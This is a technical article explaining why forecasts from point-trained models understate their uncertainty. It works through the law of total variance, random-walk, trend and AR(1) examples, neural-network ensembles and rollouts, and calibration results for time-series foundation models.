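# Overconfident forecast uncertainty from point-trained models, and the Bayesian correction

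## What does a forecast's spread claim, and where does it come from?

A forecast is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is smaller than its actual errors. This is common in models that are trained to predict a single best value, usually by minimising squared error, and get their uncertainty from a separate calculation afterwards. It occurs in sales planning, economics, weather prediction and neural networks, and in many settings it gets worse at longer horizons. Bayesian methods average over many possible versions of a model instead of picking one, which restores part of the missing uncertainty.

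A point forecast is a single number, such as 3830 for the next value of a share index. A probabilistic forecast is a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the values the future quantity might take. In their survey *Beyond Point Forecasts*, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) name some of the people who need the distribution: health authorities planning hospital capacity, operators balancing a power grid, and financial risk managers, who care more about the extremes than the average.

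A forecast's spread is the standard deviation of its predictive distribution. Most users see the spread as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. If the distribution is Gaussian, the 95% interval runs 1.96 standard deviations either side of the point forecast. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* calculates this interval for the Dow Jones index. The "naïve" method forecasts that the next value will equal the last one, 3830. Its past errors have a standard deviation of 22, so the 95% interval for the next value is 3787 to 3873. The naïve method's spread grows with the square root of the horizon h, the number of steps ahead, so the interval at ten steps is 3694 to 3966.

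A prediction interval is a range for a future value. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, uses "confidence interval" only for a range around a fixed but unknown parameter, such as a true average. Anyone can check a prediction interval once the future value is observed. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals over many forecasts, and it should be near 95% for 95% intervals. Calibration is the more general agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, and it is useful only if the forecast is also calibrated.

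The stated probability applies to one horizon at a time. If a company forecasts sales for each month of the coming year with a 95% interval for each, the chance that all twelve outcomes fall inside their intervals would be about 54% if the misses were independent.

### Noise and doubt about the parameters

Suppose a shop forecasts next month's sales by averaging the past n months. Sales vary from month to month and would do so even if the shop knew the true average exactly. This is noise uncertainty, which the machine-learning literature calls aleatoric. The shop also has only an estimate of the true average, and that estimate is somewhat wrong because n is finite. This is parameter uncertainty, one part of what the same literature calls epistemic uncertainty. If monthly sales are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast error is

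σ² + σ²/n

where the first term is noise, which no amount of data will shrink, and the second is parameter uncertainty, which fades as n grows.

The same split exists for any model with parameters θ. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write it as the law of total variance:

Var(y) = E(Var(y | θ)) + Var(E(y | θ))

The outer expectation and variance are both over the parameter values that remain plausible given the data. The first term is the predicted noise, averaged over those values. The second is how much the predicted mean varies across them. Treating the fitted value of θ as the true one sets the second term to zero.

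The boundary between the terms depends partly on the model. A die roll is noise to someone who knows only that the die is fair, but it would be predictable with enough detail about the throw. Radioactive decay, as Haußmann and colleagues note, stays random under any model. Researchers also dispute the usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) collects the objections, including that where an uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it are separate questions. The dispute hardly matters for the shop's average. It matters more for a large neural network, where many different weight settings can give the same predictions, so doubt about the weights persists after the predictions have settled.

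Haußmann and colleagues also list two other sources of epistemic uncertainty, a family of models that does not contain the truth and a future that differs from the past. The formula above includes neither when the plausible versions all belong to one family.

### Why squared error yields a best guess and no spread

Let Y be the outcome, x the information available at forecast time, and a the number that the model issues. The expected squared error is

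E((Y − a)² | x) = Var(Y | x) + (E(Y | x) − a)²

Only the second term on the right contains a, and it is zero when a equals E(Y | x), the average outcome over all cases with the same x. This conditional mean is therefore the best possible answer under squared error. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives the same result by setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero.

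The best point forecast depends on the loss. Under absolute error it is the median, which can be far from the mean. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price whose conditional median is only 0.455 times its conditional mean. A forecaster who knew the true process and issued the mean each day had an average absolute error of 0.97, while a "pessimist" who issued 0.05 every day had an error of 0.96. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which loss or which summary of the distribution applies, but he also holds that forecasts should be distributions.

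The spread, Var(Y | x), adds to the loss in the identity above but doesn't affect the best a. Suppose two days both have an expected temperature of 10 degrees, but one has settled weather and the other has a front that may or may not arrive. The ideal squared-error forecast is 10 for both, and the loss doesn't reward a model for distinguishing them.

The link to the Gaussian distribution makes the hidden assumption explicit. Suppose each training outcome yᵢ equals the model's prediction f(xᵢ) plus Gaussian noise with a constant standard deviation σ. Up to sign, the log-likelihood of n independent outcomes (the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to them) is

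(n/2) log(2πσ²) + (1/(2σ²)) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

For any fixed σ, the f that minimises this also minimises the sum of squared errors. Minimising squared error is therefore the same as fitting a Gaussian with one width for every input, and for every horizon too if the loss pools several horizons. The σ² that then minimises the expression is the mean squared training error, as *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) shows, and this holds whether or not the real errors are Gaussian. Minimising absolute error is likewise the same as fitting a Laplace distribution with a constant scale. *Halo* (2026) describes squared and absolute error as the two most common losses in deep learning for time series, so much of current practice starts from a constant width that is hard to defend.

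A sequence of conditional means is also not a realistic trajectory. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that it is smoother than real ones, because averaging over possible futures cancels their ups and downs. A planner therefore cannot use it to tell how likely demand is to cross a threshold during the week.

### How a point-trained model gets a spread afterwards

Many users receive only point forecasts, and someone has to build the intervals around them. Four methods are in common use.

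The simplest method takes the standard deviation of the model's residuals, its errors on the data used for fitting, and multiplies it by a constant. Besher and colleagues trace this to the control charts of factory quality control, where a multiplier of 1.5 should cover about 86% of outcomes if errors are Gaussian. The method needs one number and no change to the model, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally large at all times. Their survey reports severe miscalibration where this assumption fails, especially several steps ahead, as in epidemic forecasting. A variant adds randomly drawn past residuals to the point forecast, which removes the Gaussian assumption but still relies on future errors resembling training errors, and they often do not. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to the airline data, a standard series, whose one-step errors on new data typically had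 about twice the standard deviation of their training errors. The ratio was worse for the more complicated networks, which fitted the training data better. Errors on data the model has not seen are safer to use, and *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) offers a framework that accepts either kind, rescaling training residuals to match the errors expected out of sample.

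Classical statistical models come with a formula for the spread at each horizon. For exponential smoothing, which forecasts with a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast, the error variance at horizon h is

(1 + (h − 1)α²) σ²

where α is the weight on the latest observation and σ² the one-step error variance. With α = 1 this is the naïve method and its square-root growth. The derivation treats α as known, and forecasters customarily substitute the fitted value, which makes the result a plug-in forecast. The substitution matters because α controls how fast the interval widens. A fitted value of 0.3 puts the ten-step spread at 1.35 times the one-step spread and a fitted value of 0.4 puts it at 1.56 times, yet the formula has no term for doubt between the two. Chatfield judges the substitution usually adequate, except for short series and models with many parameters.

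A popular shortcut with neural networks is to train several copies from different random starting points and use their disagreement as the spread. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) tested this with five networks trained on squared error to predict a song's year of release. The 80% intervals contained 20% of the outcomes. The law of total variance explains how they could fall so far short. Each network estimates the conditional mean, so their disagreement can reflect only the second term, doubt about the model, and leaves out the noise entirely. With unlimited data and perfect training, networks flexible enough to represent the conditional mean would all agree on it, and the spread would shrink to zero even though similar-sounding songs would still come from different years.

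A network can instead learn the spread through a second output, σ²(x), alongside the mean μ(x). Training then minimises

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Raising the variance shrinks the second term of the loss and enlarges the first, and the expected loss is lowest when σ²(x) equals the expected squared error at that x. Because this changes the training loss, the model is strictly no longer point-trained. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that an ensemble of such networks was well calibrated on the song data, though its point forecasts were slightly worse on some other datasets. *Halo* reports evidence that the extra output can improve the point forecast, so the effect on accuracy probably varies with the problem. The known weakness, discussed in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), is variance overfitting. A network with more parameters than data points can fit its training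 outcomes almost exactly, and the variance output then learns from errors close to zero. Even a perfect variance output would cover only the noise in the outcomes, since it comes from one set of fitted weights.

Some current systems skip the point forecast and directly output quantiles, the values that the outcome should fall below with probability 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Examples include Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, three of the 14 pretrained forecasting models covered in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

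### What a spread of half the right size does to its user

A forecaster who estimated the spread from the training errors of Chatfield's neural networks would have reported about half the true spread. With Gaussian errors, a nominal 95% interval would then reach only 0.98 true standard deviations either side of the forecast, and about 33% of outcomes would fall outside it instead of the expected 5%.

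Shortfalls of that size occur in published systems, including some that are not point-trained. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026) tested DeepNPTS, a neural forecaster that learns how to draw samples from past values, on the six datasets its developers had used. DeepNPTS's 95% intervals covered 66% of outcomes on average. The misses came in clumps, with nearly every step missed in the worst tenth of test windows, so a uniformly halved spread does not explain them. Manokhin's own method, which reuses past values and past errors without any training, covered 89%.

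Whether a forecast's spread matters depends on the user. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, distinguishes five types, from low-stakes users, who can do without the spread, to risk avoiders, who want to limit the chance of a bad outcome and therefore act on the edge of the distribution. A manufacturer deciding how much stock to make is often a risk avoider, since too much stock ties up money and too little loses sales. Suppose expected monthly demand is 100 units with a true standard deviation of 20, and the firm will accept running out in one month out of forty. It should make 139 units. If the model's standard deviation is 10, the firm makes 120 and runs out in about one month out of six, even though the point forecast is correct.

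A spread that is too narrow does the most damage to users who need the most certainty, such as banks, whose capital rules work at the 99% level. Halving the spread cuts the coverage of a 99% interval to about 80%, so misses become twenty times as frequent as the user was told to expect.

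## Why is the spread too small, and when does the gap grow with the horizon?

A plug-in forecast is too narrow because it leaves out parameter uncertainty, the second term in the law of total variance. For an outcome h steps ahead, the law reads

Var(yₙ₊ₕ) = E(Var(yₙ₊ₕ | θ)) + Var(E(yₙ₊ₕ | θ))

The first term is now the noise that builds up over h steps. The second is the variance of the h-step point forecast across the parameter values still plausible after n observations. Ericsson and Marquez (1989), in *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models*, noted that future noise and estimated coefficients both make a forecast uncertain, but that in practice confidence intervals usually include only the noise.

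The size of the missing term depends on how sensitive the point forecast is to the parameter. If fₕ(θ) is the h-step point forecast and the doubt about θ is small, the second term is approximately

(dfₕ/dθ)² × Var(θ)

The data determine Var(θ), which is the same for every horizon, so the horizon matters only through the derivative. The gap between the true spread and the plug-in spread widens when the derivative grows faster than the standard deviation of the accumulated noise, and narrows when the derivative grows more slowly or shrinks.

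### A random walk with unknown drift

Suppose a firm's sales, on a log scale, change each month by a constant drift μ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The firm knows σ and estimates μ by the average of its past n monthly changes, which has variance σ²/n. Its forecast for h months ahead is the latest value plus h times the estimated drift, μ̂. The forecast error is

(εₙ₊₁ + … + εₙ₊ₕ) − h(μ̂ − μ)

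Future noise is independent of the past noise that made μ̂ wrong, so the variances add:

hσ² + h²σ²/n = hσ²(1 + h/n)

The plug-in forecast variance is only hσ². *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) gives the same two formulas for known and estimated drift.

With n = 50, the plug-in spread is too small by a factor of 1.10 at h = 10 and 1.41 at h = 50. A nominal 95% interval therefore covers about 93% of outcomes at h = 10 and about 83% at h = 50. At h = 1 it covers 94.8%, so someone who checked only one-step forecasts would find almost nothing wrong.

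The gap widens with the horizon h because errors in the estimated drift accumulate faster than noise. Good and bad months partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows with √h. An error in the drift pushes the forecast in the same direction every month, so its effect grows with h. Clements and Hendry simulated series with growth of 2.5% per period and noise of 5%, and estimated the drift from 100 observations. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.47 percentage points, close to the theoretical 0.5. An error of half a point per period adds up to 50 points after 100 periods, which equals the standard deviation of the accumulated noise (5 × √100).

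The problem is perhaps easiest to see in a forecast of an average. In the online appendix to Lunsford and West's *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024), the variance of a forecast of average growth over the next h years is (1/h + 1/n)σ², which is the drift formula divided by h². Averaging over a longer period shrinks the noise term, 1/h, but leaves 1/n unchanged. A plug-in forecast omits the 1/n term, so its spread shrinks toward zero as the period lengthens, although the forecaster knows no more about the true growth rate.

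### A straight trend fitted to 20 points

In a trend model, each outcome is a point on a straight line plus independent noise that does not accumulate from one period to the next. The plug-in spread is therefore σ at every horizon.

The true spread follows from the regression formula. Write the fitted line as ȳ + γ̂(t − t̄), where ȳ is the average outcome, t̄ the average time and γ̂ the fitted slope. The average has variance σ²/n. The slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes,

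γ̂ = Σ(t − t̄)yₜ / Σ(t − t̄)²

so its variance is σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². The errors in ȳ and γ̂ are uncorrelated. Adding the fresh noise at a future time t*, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² (1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

For 20 points at times 1 to 20, t̄ is 10.5 and Σ(t − t̄)² is 665. At time 21 the bracket is 1 + 0.05 + 110.25/665 = 1.216, and its square root is 1.10. At time 40 it is 1 + 0.05 + 870.25/665 = 2.359, and its square root is 1.54. The plug-in standard deviation is too small by these factors, so a nominal 95% interval covers about 92% of outcomes at time 21 and about 80% at time 40.

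An error in the slope shifts the forecast in proportion to its distance from the middle of the data, and time 40 is almost three times as far from the middle as time 21. This matters much less for longer records. Clements and Hendry approximate the bracket as 1 + 4/n + 12h/n² + 12h²/n³, which is 1 + 28/n when the horizon is as long as the record. With 100 observations, the correct standard deviation is then 13% larger than the one that ignores estimation error. For the random walk it is 41% larger at h = n for any n, because the drift is much harder to estimate than the slope of a line with independent errors.

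Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that when the parameters are uncertain, the forecast variance grows with the square of the horizon for both the random walk and the trend model. With known parameters, it would grow linearly for the random walk and stay bounded for the trend. Clements and Hendry object that the result requires the length of the record to stay fixed while the horizon goes to infinity. If the record lengthens along with the horizon, even slowly, the random walk's variance eventually far exceeds the trend's, much as it does with known parameters. They are right about how the two models compare in the limit, but anyone issuing a forecast today has a fixed record, so their intervals should widen in line with the quadratic growth in variance.

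### When the gap stops growing

In some models, such as a regression on a seasonal cycle, the gap does not grow with the horizon. Hitchcock's course slides *STAT 520* use such a regression to forecast the June 1976 temperature in Dubuque. They give a 95% interval of 68.3 ± 1.96 × 3.7 degrees and note that it would be correct only if the model's parameters were known exactly. A cycle with one sine and one cosine term has three coefficients. If the data span whole years, uncertainty about these coefficients adds 3σ²/n to the variance at every horizon, because the sine and cosine stay within the range they had in the data. With ten years of monthly data, leaving out this term makes the standard deviation about 1% too small, whether the forecast is for next month or for a month ten years away.

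A more interesting case is the stationary first-order autoregression, or AR(1) process,

yₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

with β between −1 and 1. Each value keeps a fraction β of the previous one, so shocks fade. The h-step point forecast is βʰyₙ. Its derivative with respect to β is hβʰ⁻¹yₙ, in which the factor h grows while βʰ⁻¹ shrinks. The variance of the estimated β is about (1 − β²)/n and the average of yₙ² is σ²/(1 − β²), so the missing term is on average

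σ²h²β²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ / n

Magnus and Pesaran (1989) discuss this approximation in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model*. When β is 0.8, the term quadruples between one step ahead and four or five, then falls, and has almost vanished by twenty steps. It falls because a distant forecast is close to the long-run average of zero whatever β is, so an error in β has little effect.

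Even at its peak the effect is small on average, with the plug-in spread at most 2% too small when β = 0.8 and n = 50. But the derivative contains the current value yₙ, so the effect is larger when yₙ is far from the series average. If yₙ is three standard deviations away, perhaps during a crisis, the spread four steps ahead is about 15% too small.

The total error can also peak, because the parameter term can shrink faster than the noise term grows. Ericsson and Marquez found that for the dynamics typical of econometric models, the mean squared forecast error is often largest between one and twelve periods ahead. In the approximation above, with β = 0.8 and n = 20, it peaks at nine steps.

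Most real series do not have a known average of zero, and adding an unknown intercept to the model changes the picture. Magnus and Pesaran give the extra term, with n observations, as approximately

(σ²/(n − 1)) × ((1 − βʰ)/(1 − β))²

This term rises with the horizon and then levels off, because a distant forecast is close to the estimated average, which has some error. As β approaches 1, the squared bracket approaches h², as in the random walk's drift term. The gap therefore levels off later and higher as the series becomes more persistent, and in the limiting case of a random walk it keeps growing.

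Magnus and Pesaran also computed the errors exactly for short series. With 20 observations, an unknown intercept and β = 0.8, the forecast standard deviation was 7% too small one step ahead and 15% too small four steps ahead. With β = 0, the shortfall fell from about 6% to 3% over the same horizons. A forecaster who does not know that β is 0 multiplies the latest value by a small spurious coefficient. Forecasts at longer horizons use higher powers of that coefficient, which are close to zero, so it adds little error. The exact and approximate results agree well except when β is near 1 or −1.

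The table compares the models for n = 50 and a known σ. Each entry is the true spread divided by the plug-in spread, and the autoregressive rows use the approximations above with β = 0.8.

| Model | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 10 | h = 20 | h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, unknown drift | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Straight trend | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| AR(1), unknown coefficient and intercept | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
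| AR(1), unknown coefficient only | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So the parameters that matter most at long horizons are those that set a growth rate, followed by those that set a long-run level. Clements and Hendry similarly conclude that short-run dynamics add terms of order 1/n that do not depend on the horizon and so cannot change how the variance grows. Lunsford and West, who forecast averages over 10 to 50 years, allow for uncertainty about the intercept in their AR(1) model but treat the coefficient as known, which is reasonable at such horizons unless β is close to 1.

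Chatfield says parameter uncertainty can matter when a series has fewer than about 50 observations. The table fits this for short horizons, but for a growing series the ratio of h to n is a better guide than n alone. A record of 200 months is long by Chatfield's standard, but for a 200-month forecast from a random walk with estimated drift, the correct spread is still 41% larger than the forecast's.

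### Training residuals understate the noise

So far we have assumed that σ is known. In practice the forecaster estimates it from the model's errors on the training data, and these errors are too small because the model was fitted to that same data.

The shop that forecasts with its average sales shows how this happens. For n observations with true average μ and sample average x̄,

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

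The left side has expected value nσ². The last term has expected value σ², since x̄ has variance σ²/n. The sum of squared residuals therefore has expected value (n − 1)σ², and dividing it by n gives an estimate of σ² that is too low on average. The sample average is closer to the data than the true average is, because it minimizes the sum of squares.

In a linear regression with p coefficients, the expected sum of squared residuals is (n − p)σ². Maximizing the Gaussian likelihood gives the mean squared training error as the estimate of σ², which divides this sum by n. The standard correction divides by n − p instead, which makes the estimate unbiased. Lunsford and West divide by n − 1 when the model has only a mean. For the AR(1) they divide by n − 3, since the first observation has no predecessor and the model has two coefficients.

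New data are also harder to predict than the noise alone would suggest. Each training outcome pulls its own fitted value towards itself with some weight ℓᵢ, called its leverage, and the n leverages add up to p. A training residual has variance σ²(1 − ℓᵢ). A new outcome with the same inputs exerts no pull on the fit, and its error has variance σ²(1 + ℓᵢ). Averaged over the data, these variances are

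training: σ²(1 − p/n)  new data: σ²(1 + p/n)

Both shortfalls come from the same fitted coefficients. Dividing by n − p corrects the first, but the plug-in forecast still omits the second, which is the extra prediction error from estimating the coefficients. This error also arises outside regression. Chan, Huang and Ing (2013), in *Moment bounds and mean squared prediction errors of long-memory time series*, proved that for series whose correlations decay very slowly, the extra one-step prediction error from estimation is also proportional to the number of parameters.

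The ratio of the two standard deviations is √((n + p)/(n − p)), which is 1.11 with ten observations per coefficient and 1.73 with two. It reaches 2, the ratio that Chatfield reported for neural networks on the airline data, with 0.6 coefficients per observation. The formula is for linear regression and applies only roughly to networks, but it explains why the more complicated networks had both the better fit and the larger ratio. For a network with more weights than observations, n − p is negative and the correction makes no sense. Statisticians then replace p with an effective number of parameters, which adds up how much each fitted value changes per unit change in its own training outcome. A network that reproduces every training outcome exactly has n effective parameters, and its training residuals carry no information about the noise.

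The correction also doesn't account for the search that came before the final fit, because the p in n − p counts only the parameters of the chosen model. Chatfield points out that if an analyst tries many models and keeps the one that fits best, the fit will look better than it is.

The two errors multiply. For the trend fitted to 20 points, dividing by 20 instead of 18 makes the estimate of σ about 5% too low. The standard deviation is then too small by a factor of 1.16 at time 21 and 1.62 at time 40, instead of 1.10 and 1.54. Even the corrected σ is only an estimate, so textbooks replace the Gaussian multiplier of 1.96 with one from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.10 here. Chatfield considers that refinement unimportant unless the series has fewer than about 20 observations.

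### Plug-in intervals when the model is right

Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, measured the combined shortfall in a simulation. They generated series from the additive Holt-Winters model, a form of exponential smoothing with a level, a growth rate and a seasonal pattern, and then fitted the same model to them. Any shortfall therefore came from estimation, not from using the wrong model, which is another source of error in real data. They scored each method by its actual coverage as a percentage of the nominal coverage, pooled over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals.

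For quarterly series, plug-in intervals reached 92% of nominal coverage with 72 observations, 83% with 36, and only 68% with 16. The last figure is much lower than the drift formula would suggest because the model has nine parameters: three smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting growth rate and four seasonal effects. Fitting them to 16 observations leaves very little information about the noise. For this case, the linear formula above gives about 70% coverage for a 95% interval. Occasional outliers made almost no difference, so the Gaussian assumption did not cause the shortfall.

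The gap did not always grow with the horizon. For quarterly series, plug-in coverage fell steadily from 88% of nominal at one quarter ahead to 78% at six, and stayed there up to eight. Snyder and colleagues conclude that the shortfall is worse at longer horizons. In their monthly series, however, coverage fell from 82% of nominal at one month to 77% at three to six months, then recovered to 88% at 24 months.

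## How do neural networks lose spread over many forecast steps?

In the autoregressive examples above, parameter uncertainty made the true spread at most 9% larger than the plug-in spread. The difference was small because the classical formulas add up the noise over the whole horizon. Neural networks have no such formula, and the usual ways of making long forecasts with them can leave out most of the noise as well as the parameter uncertainty. The forecast spread can then be less than half what it should be.

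### Disagreement between networks leaves out the noise

Forecasts can omit the noise even without a long horizon, as in the song experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The 80% intervals held only 20% of outcomes, which implies a spread about a fifth of the right size if the errors were roughly Gaussian. The networks' predictions differed by less than two years, while their typical error was about nine years.

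Five likelihood-trained networks, which also learn the variance, had coverage close to the stated level on the same songs for every interval from 10% to 90%. Results on other datasets in the same appendix were similar. On concrete strength, a single likelihood-trained network had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.2 (lower is better), against 16.1 for five squared-error networks and 9.0 for ten, although the squared-error networks had smaller point errors. The squared-error networks did about as well as the others on data from a ship's propulsion plant, where point errors were close to zero, so there was hardly any noise to leave out.

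Disagreement between forecasters becomes a worse guide to uncertainty at long horizons. Suppose several forecasters each estimate the coefficient of an AR(1) process from their own 200 observations, where the true coefficient is 0.9 and the noise has standard deviation 1. By the approximation in the previous section, their forecasts differ with a standard deviation of about 0.07 one step ahead, 0.27 at ten steps and 0.02 at fifty. The outcomes have standard deviations of 1, 2.15 and 2.29 at those horizons. At fifty steps every forecast is close to the long-run average, so the forecasters almost agree even though none of them can predict the outcome.

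### Feeding forecasts back as if they were data

Many networks can forecast only a limited block of steps in one pass. To forecast further, a program appends the network's output to its input and runs the network again, and the result is called a rollout. If the program appends the mean or median, the next pass treats that value as an observation and does not account for its uncertainty.

For the same AR(1) process, the true variance h steps ahead satisfies

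Vₕ = 0.81 Vₕ₋₁ + 1

where the 1 is fresh noise and 0.81 Vₕ₋₁ is the earlier uncertainty carried forward. Starting from V₁ = 1, this gives a standard deviation of 2.28 at step 20. A one-step network that feeds back its mean sets Vₕ₋₁ to zero every time. Its point forecast is still exactly right, but it reports a spread of 1 at every horizon, and its 95% interval covers only 61% of outcomes at step 20. This is the law of total variance again, with the previous value in place of the parameters. The rollout keeps the one-step noise and drops the variance of the next forecast across possible previous values.

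Longer blocks help because a network can learn how uncertainty grows within a block. Suppose a second network forecasts five steps at once, with the correct spread for each. Its spread grows correctly up to step 5, falls back to 1 at step 6, and then grows again.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
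| One-step blocks: reported spread | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-step blocks: coverage of 95% interval | 95% | 85% | 71% | 69% | 64% | 61% |
| Five-step blocks: reported spread | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Five-step blocks: coverage of 95% interval | 95% | 95% | 95% | 69% | 91% | 89% |

If the process is not linear, the point forecast also becomes less accurate. The power of a wind turbine rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed. If the speed is equally likely to be 8 or 12 metres per second, the average of the cubes is 1120, but the cube of the average speed is 1000. A rollout that feeds the average speed forward would underestimate the average power by about 11%.

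*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes three rollout methods in current forecasting networks. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM append the median or mean forecast to the input, as in the example. Moirai 2.0 branches by appending each of its nine decile forecasts to a separate copy of the input. It then runs the network on all nine copies and reduces the resulting 81 values per step to nine new deciles. Toto samples whole paths. At each step it draws a random value from its predicted distribution and appends that to the input, and it repeats the rollout many times.

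In the AR(1) example with one-step blocks, branching restores little of the lost spread. The nine deciles have a standard deviation of 0.77 instead of 1, because none of them lies beyond the 10% and 90% points. At step 2, the correct 80% interval is ±1.72. The 81 values give ±1.31, barely wider than the ±1.28 from feeding back the median.

Sampled paths give the correct spread in this example because each path carries its own noise forward and the variance across paths follows the recursion above. Longer blocks cause a problem because most of these networks output a separate distribution for each step, with no information about how the steps move together, so the program draws each step independently. In the AR(1) process, the average of the next 20 values has a standard deviation of 1.45. The average of 20 independent draws, each from the correct distribution for its step, has a standard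 deviation of only 0.46. A network that estimates the level of a series from its recent average would therefore start the next block from paths that are much too alike. Adler and colleagues also identify this false independence as a source of bias, and note a trade-off, since shorter blocks need more passes and errors then compound faster.

### Why the best point forecasts are too smooth

Squared-error forecasts vary less across occasions than the outcomes they forecast, even with a perfect model and no rollout. Let X be the information available at forecast time and Yₕ the outcome h steps ahead. The best squared-error forecast is E(Yₕ | X). By the law of total variance, Var(Yₕ) = Var(E(Yₕ | X)) + E(Var(Yₕ | X)), and the forecast's variance is only the first term. In the AR(1) example, outcomes have a standard deviation of 2.29, while the best 20-step forecast, 0.12 times the latest value,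 has a standard deviation of only 0.28.

Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, call the second term's share of the total the conditional uncertainty gap. Here it is 19% one step ahead, 65% at five steps and 99% at twenty. They prove that whenever the gap is above zero, no deterministic forecaster can both minimise squared error and match the distribution of real outcomes, because only the conditional mean minimises squared error and its variance is smaller than that of the outcomes.

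Matching the overall distribution can greatly increase a forecast's error. In the AR(1) example, the naïve forecast, which repeats the latest value, has the lowest mean squared error of any deterministic forecast with the right distribution. Its error at 20 steps is 9.2, against 5.2 for the conditional mean. The match proves little, since repeating the latest value involves almost no insight into what will happen 20 steps later. Green and colleagues themselves caution that matching the overall distribution does not guarantee calibration or realistic paths.

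The theorem applies to single-value forecasts. A predictive distribution centred on 0.12 times the latest value, with a spread of 2.28, avoids the trade-off because its mean minimises squared error and its total variance across occasions, 0.28² + 2.28², equals that of the outcomes. Green and colleagues argue that probabilistic models do not remove the trade-off, because someone still has to choose between reporting the mean and reporting a sample. That is true for a user who needs one path, such as an engineer running a simulation, but not for a user who can work with the distribution.

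In Green and colleagues' experiments on a simulated chaotic system with added noise, the gap was 5% at 20 steps and 87% at 200. At 20 steps, the models with the lowest squared error also matched the real distribution best, but at 200 steps this was clearly no longer true. They then compared fairly simple models at each of 200 steps on nine public datasets, on subjects such as electricity, traffic, weather and exchange rates. They measured the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the forecasts to give them the same distribution as the outcomes. Accepting a squared error up to 5% above the best available reduced this distance by a median of 17.3%. However, the percentage reduction in distance exceeded the percentage increase in squared error in only about 31% of cases, so there was often no worthwhile alternative.

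The forecasting method largely determined whether a model did better on squared error or on matching the real distribution. Point forecasters that output all 200 steps at once had the lowest squared error in 60% of comparisons. Single samples from generative models that output all the steps at once came closest to the real distribution in 49%, and rolled-out point forecasts did so in 39%. Rollouts can do well on this measure despite losing much of their spread, because a nonlinear model that runs on its own output can keep fluctuating instead of settling towards the average. Even then, the interval around its path can be far too narrow. Training on squared error over several rolled-out steps, as some weather models do, pushes a network back towards the smooth average.

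Smooth forecasts may also make the rollout problem worse. If a network estimates the noise level from its recent inputs, and those inputs are its own median forecasts, its estimate will be too low. The spread it predicts for the next block would then be too small even for a one-step forecast.

### Evidence from time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a network pretrained on large collections of series and applied to new series without refitting. Adler and colleagues tested five of them: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. Their six datasets cover hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, blood glucose every five minutes, heart rate every second, daily crime reports in New York and monthly US patents. They compared these models with N-BEATS, a neural network they trained separately on each dataset, and ARIMA, a classical family of models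 that includes the AR(1) process and the random walk.

Adler and colleagues' main measure, the probabilistic calibration error, is the average absolute difference between the stated probability of each of nine predicted deciles and the share of outcomes that fell below that decile. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and they loosely treat values below 0.05 as good. The centred calibration error is the stated coverage minus the actual coverage, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, so a positive value means overconfidence. They also measured the width of the intervals relative to the range of the observed values.

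On 64-step forecasts, the foundation models were mostly well calibrated. Outside the patents data, their calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.08, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for N-BEATS and 0.13 to 0.20 for ARIMA. The foundation models' centred errors ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, with no consistent sign. On patents, every model was overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.15 and 0.26.

Adler and colleagues think the lack of bias probably comes from the training loss. These models learn quantiles directly, so they are not point-trained in the sense used here, and training penalises a spread that is too small. When they retrained the final layer of each model to output a Gaussian, the forecasts became consistently underconfident, whereas a Student's t-distribution or a mixture did about as well as quantiles. One likely reason is that a Gaussian must widen to cover rare large errors,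 which makes its intervals too wide on ordinary days.

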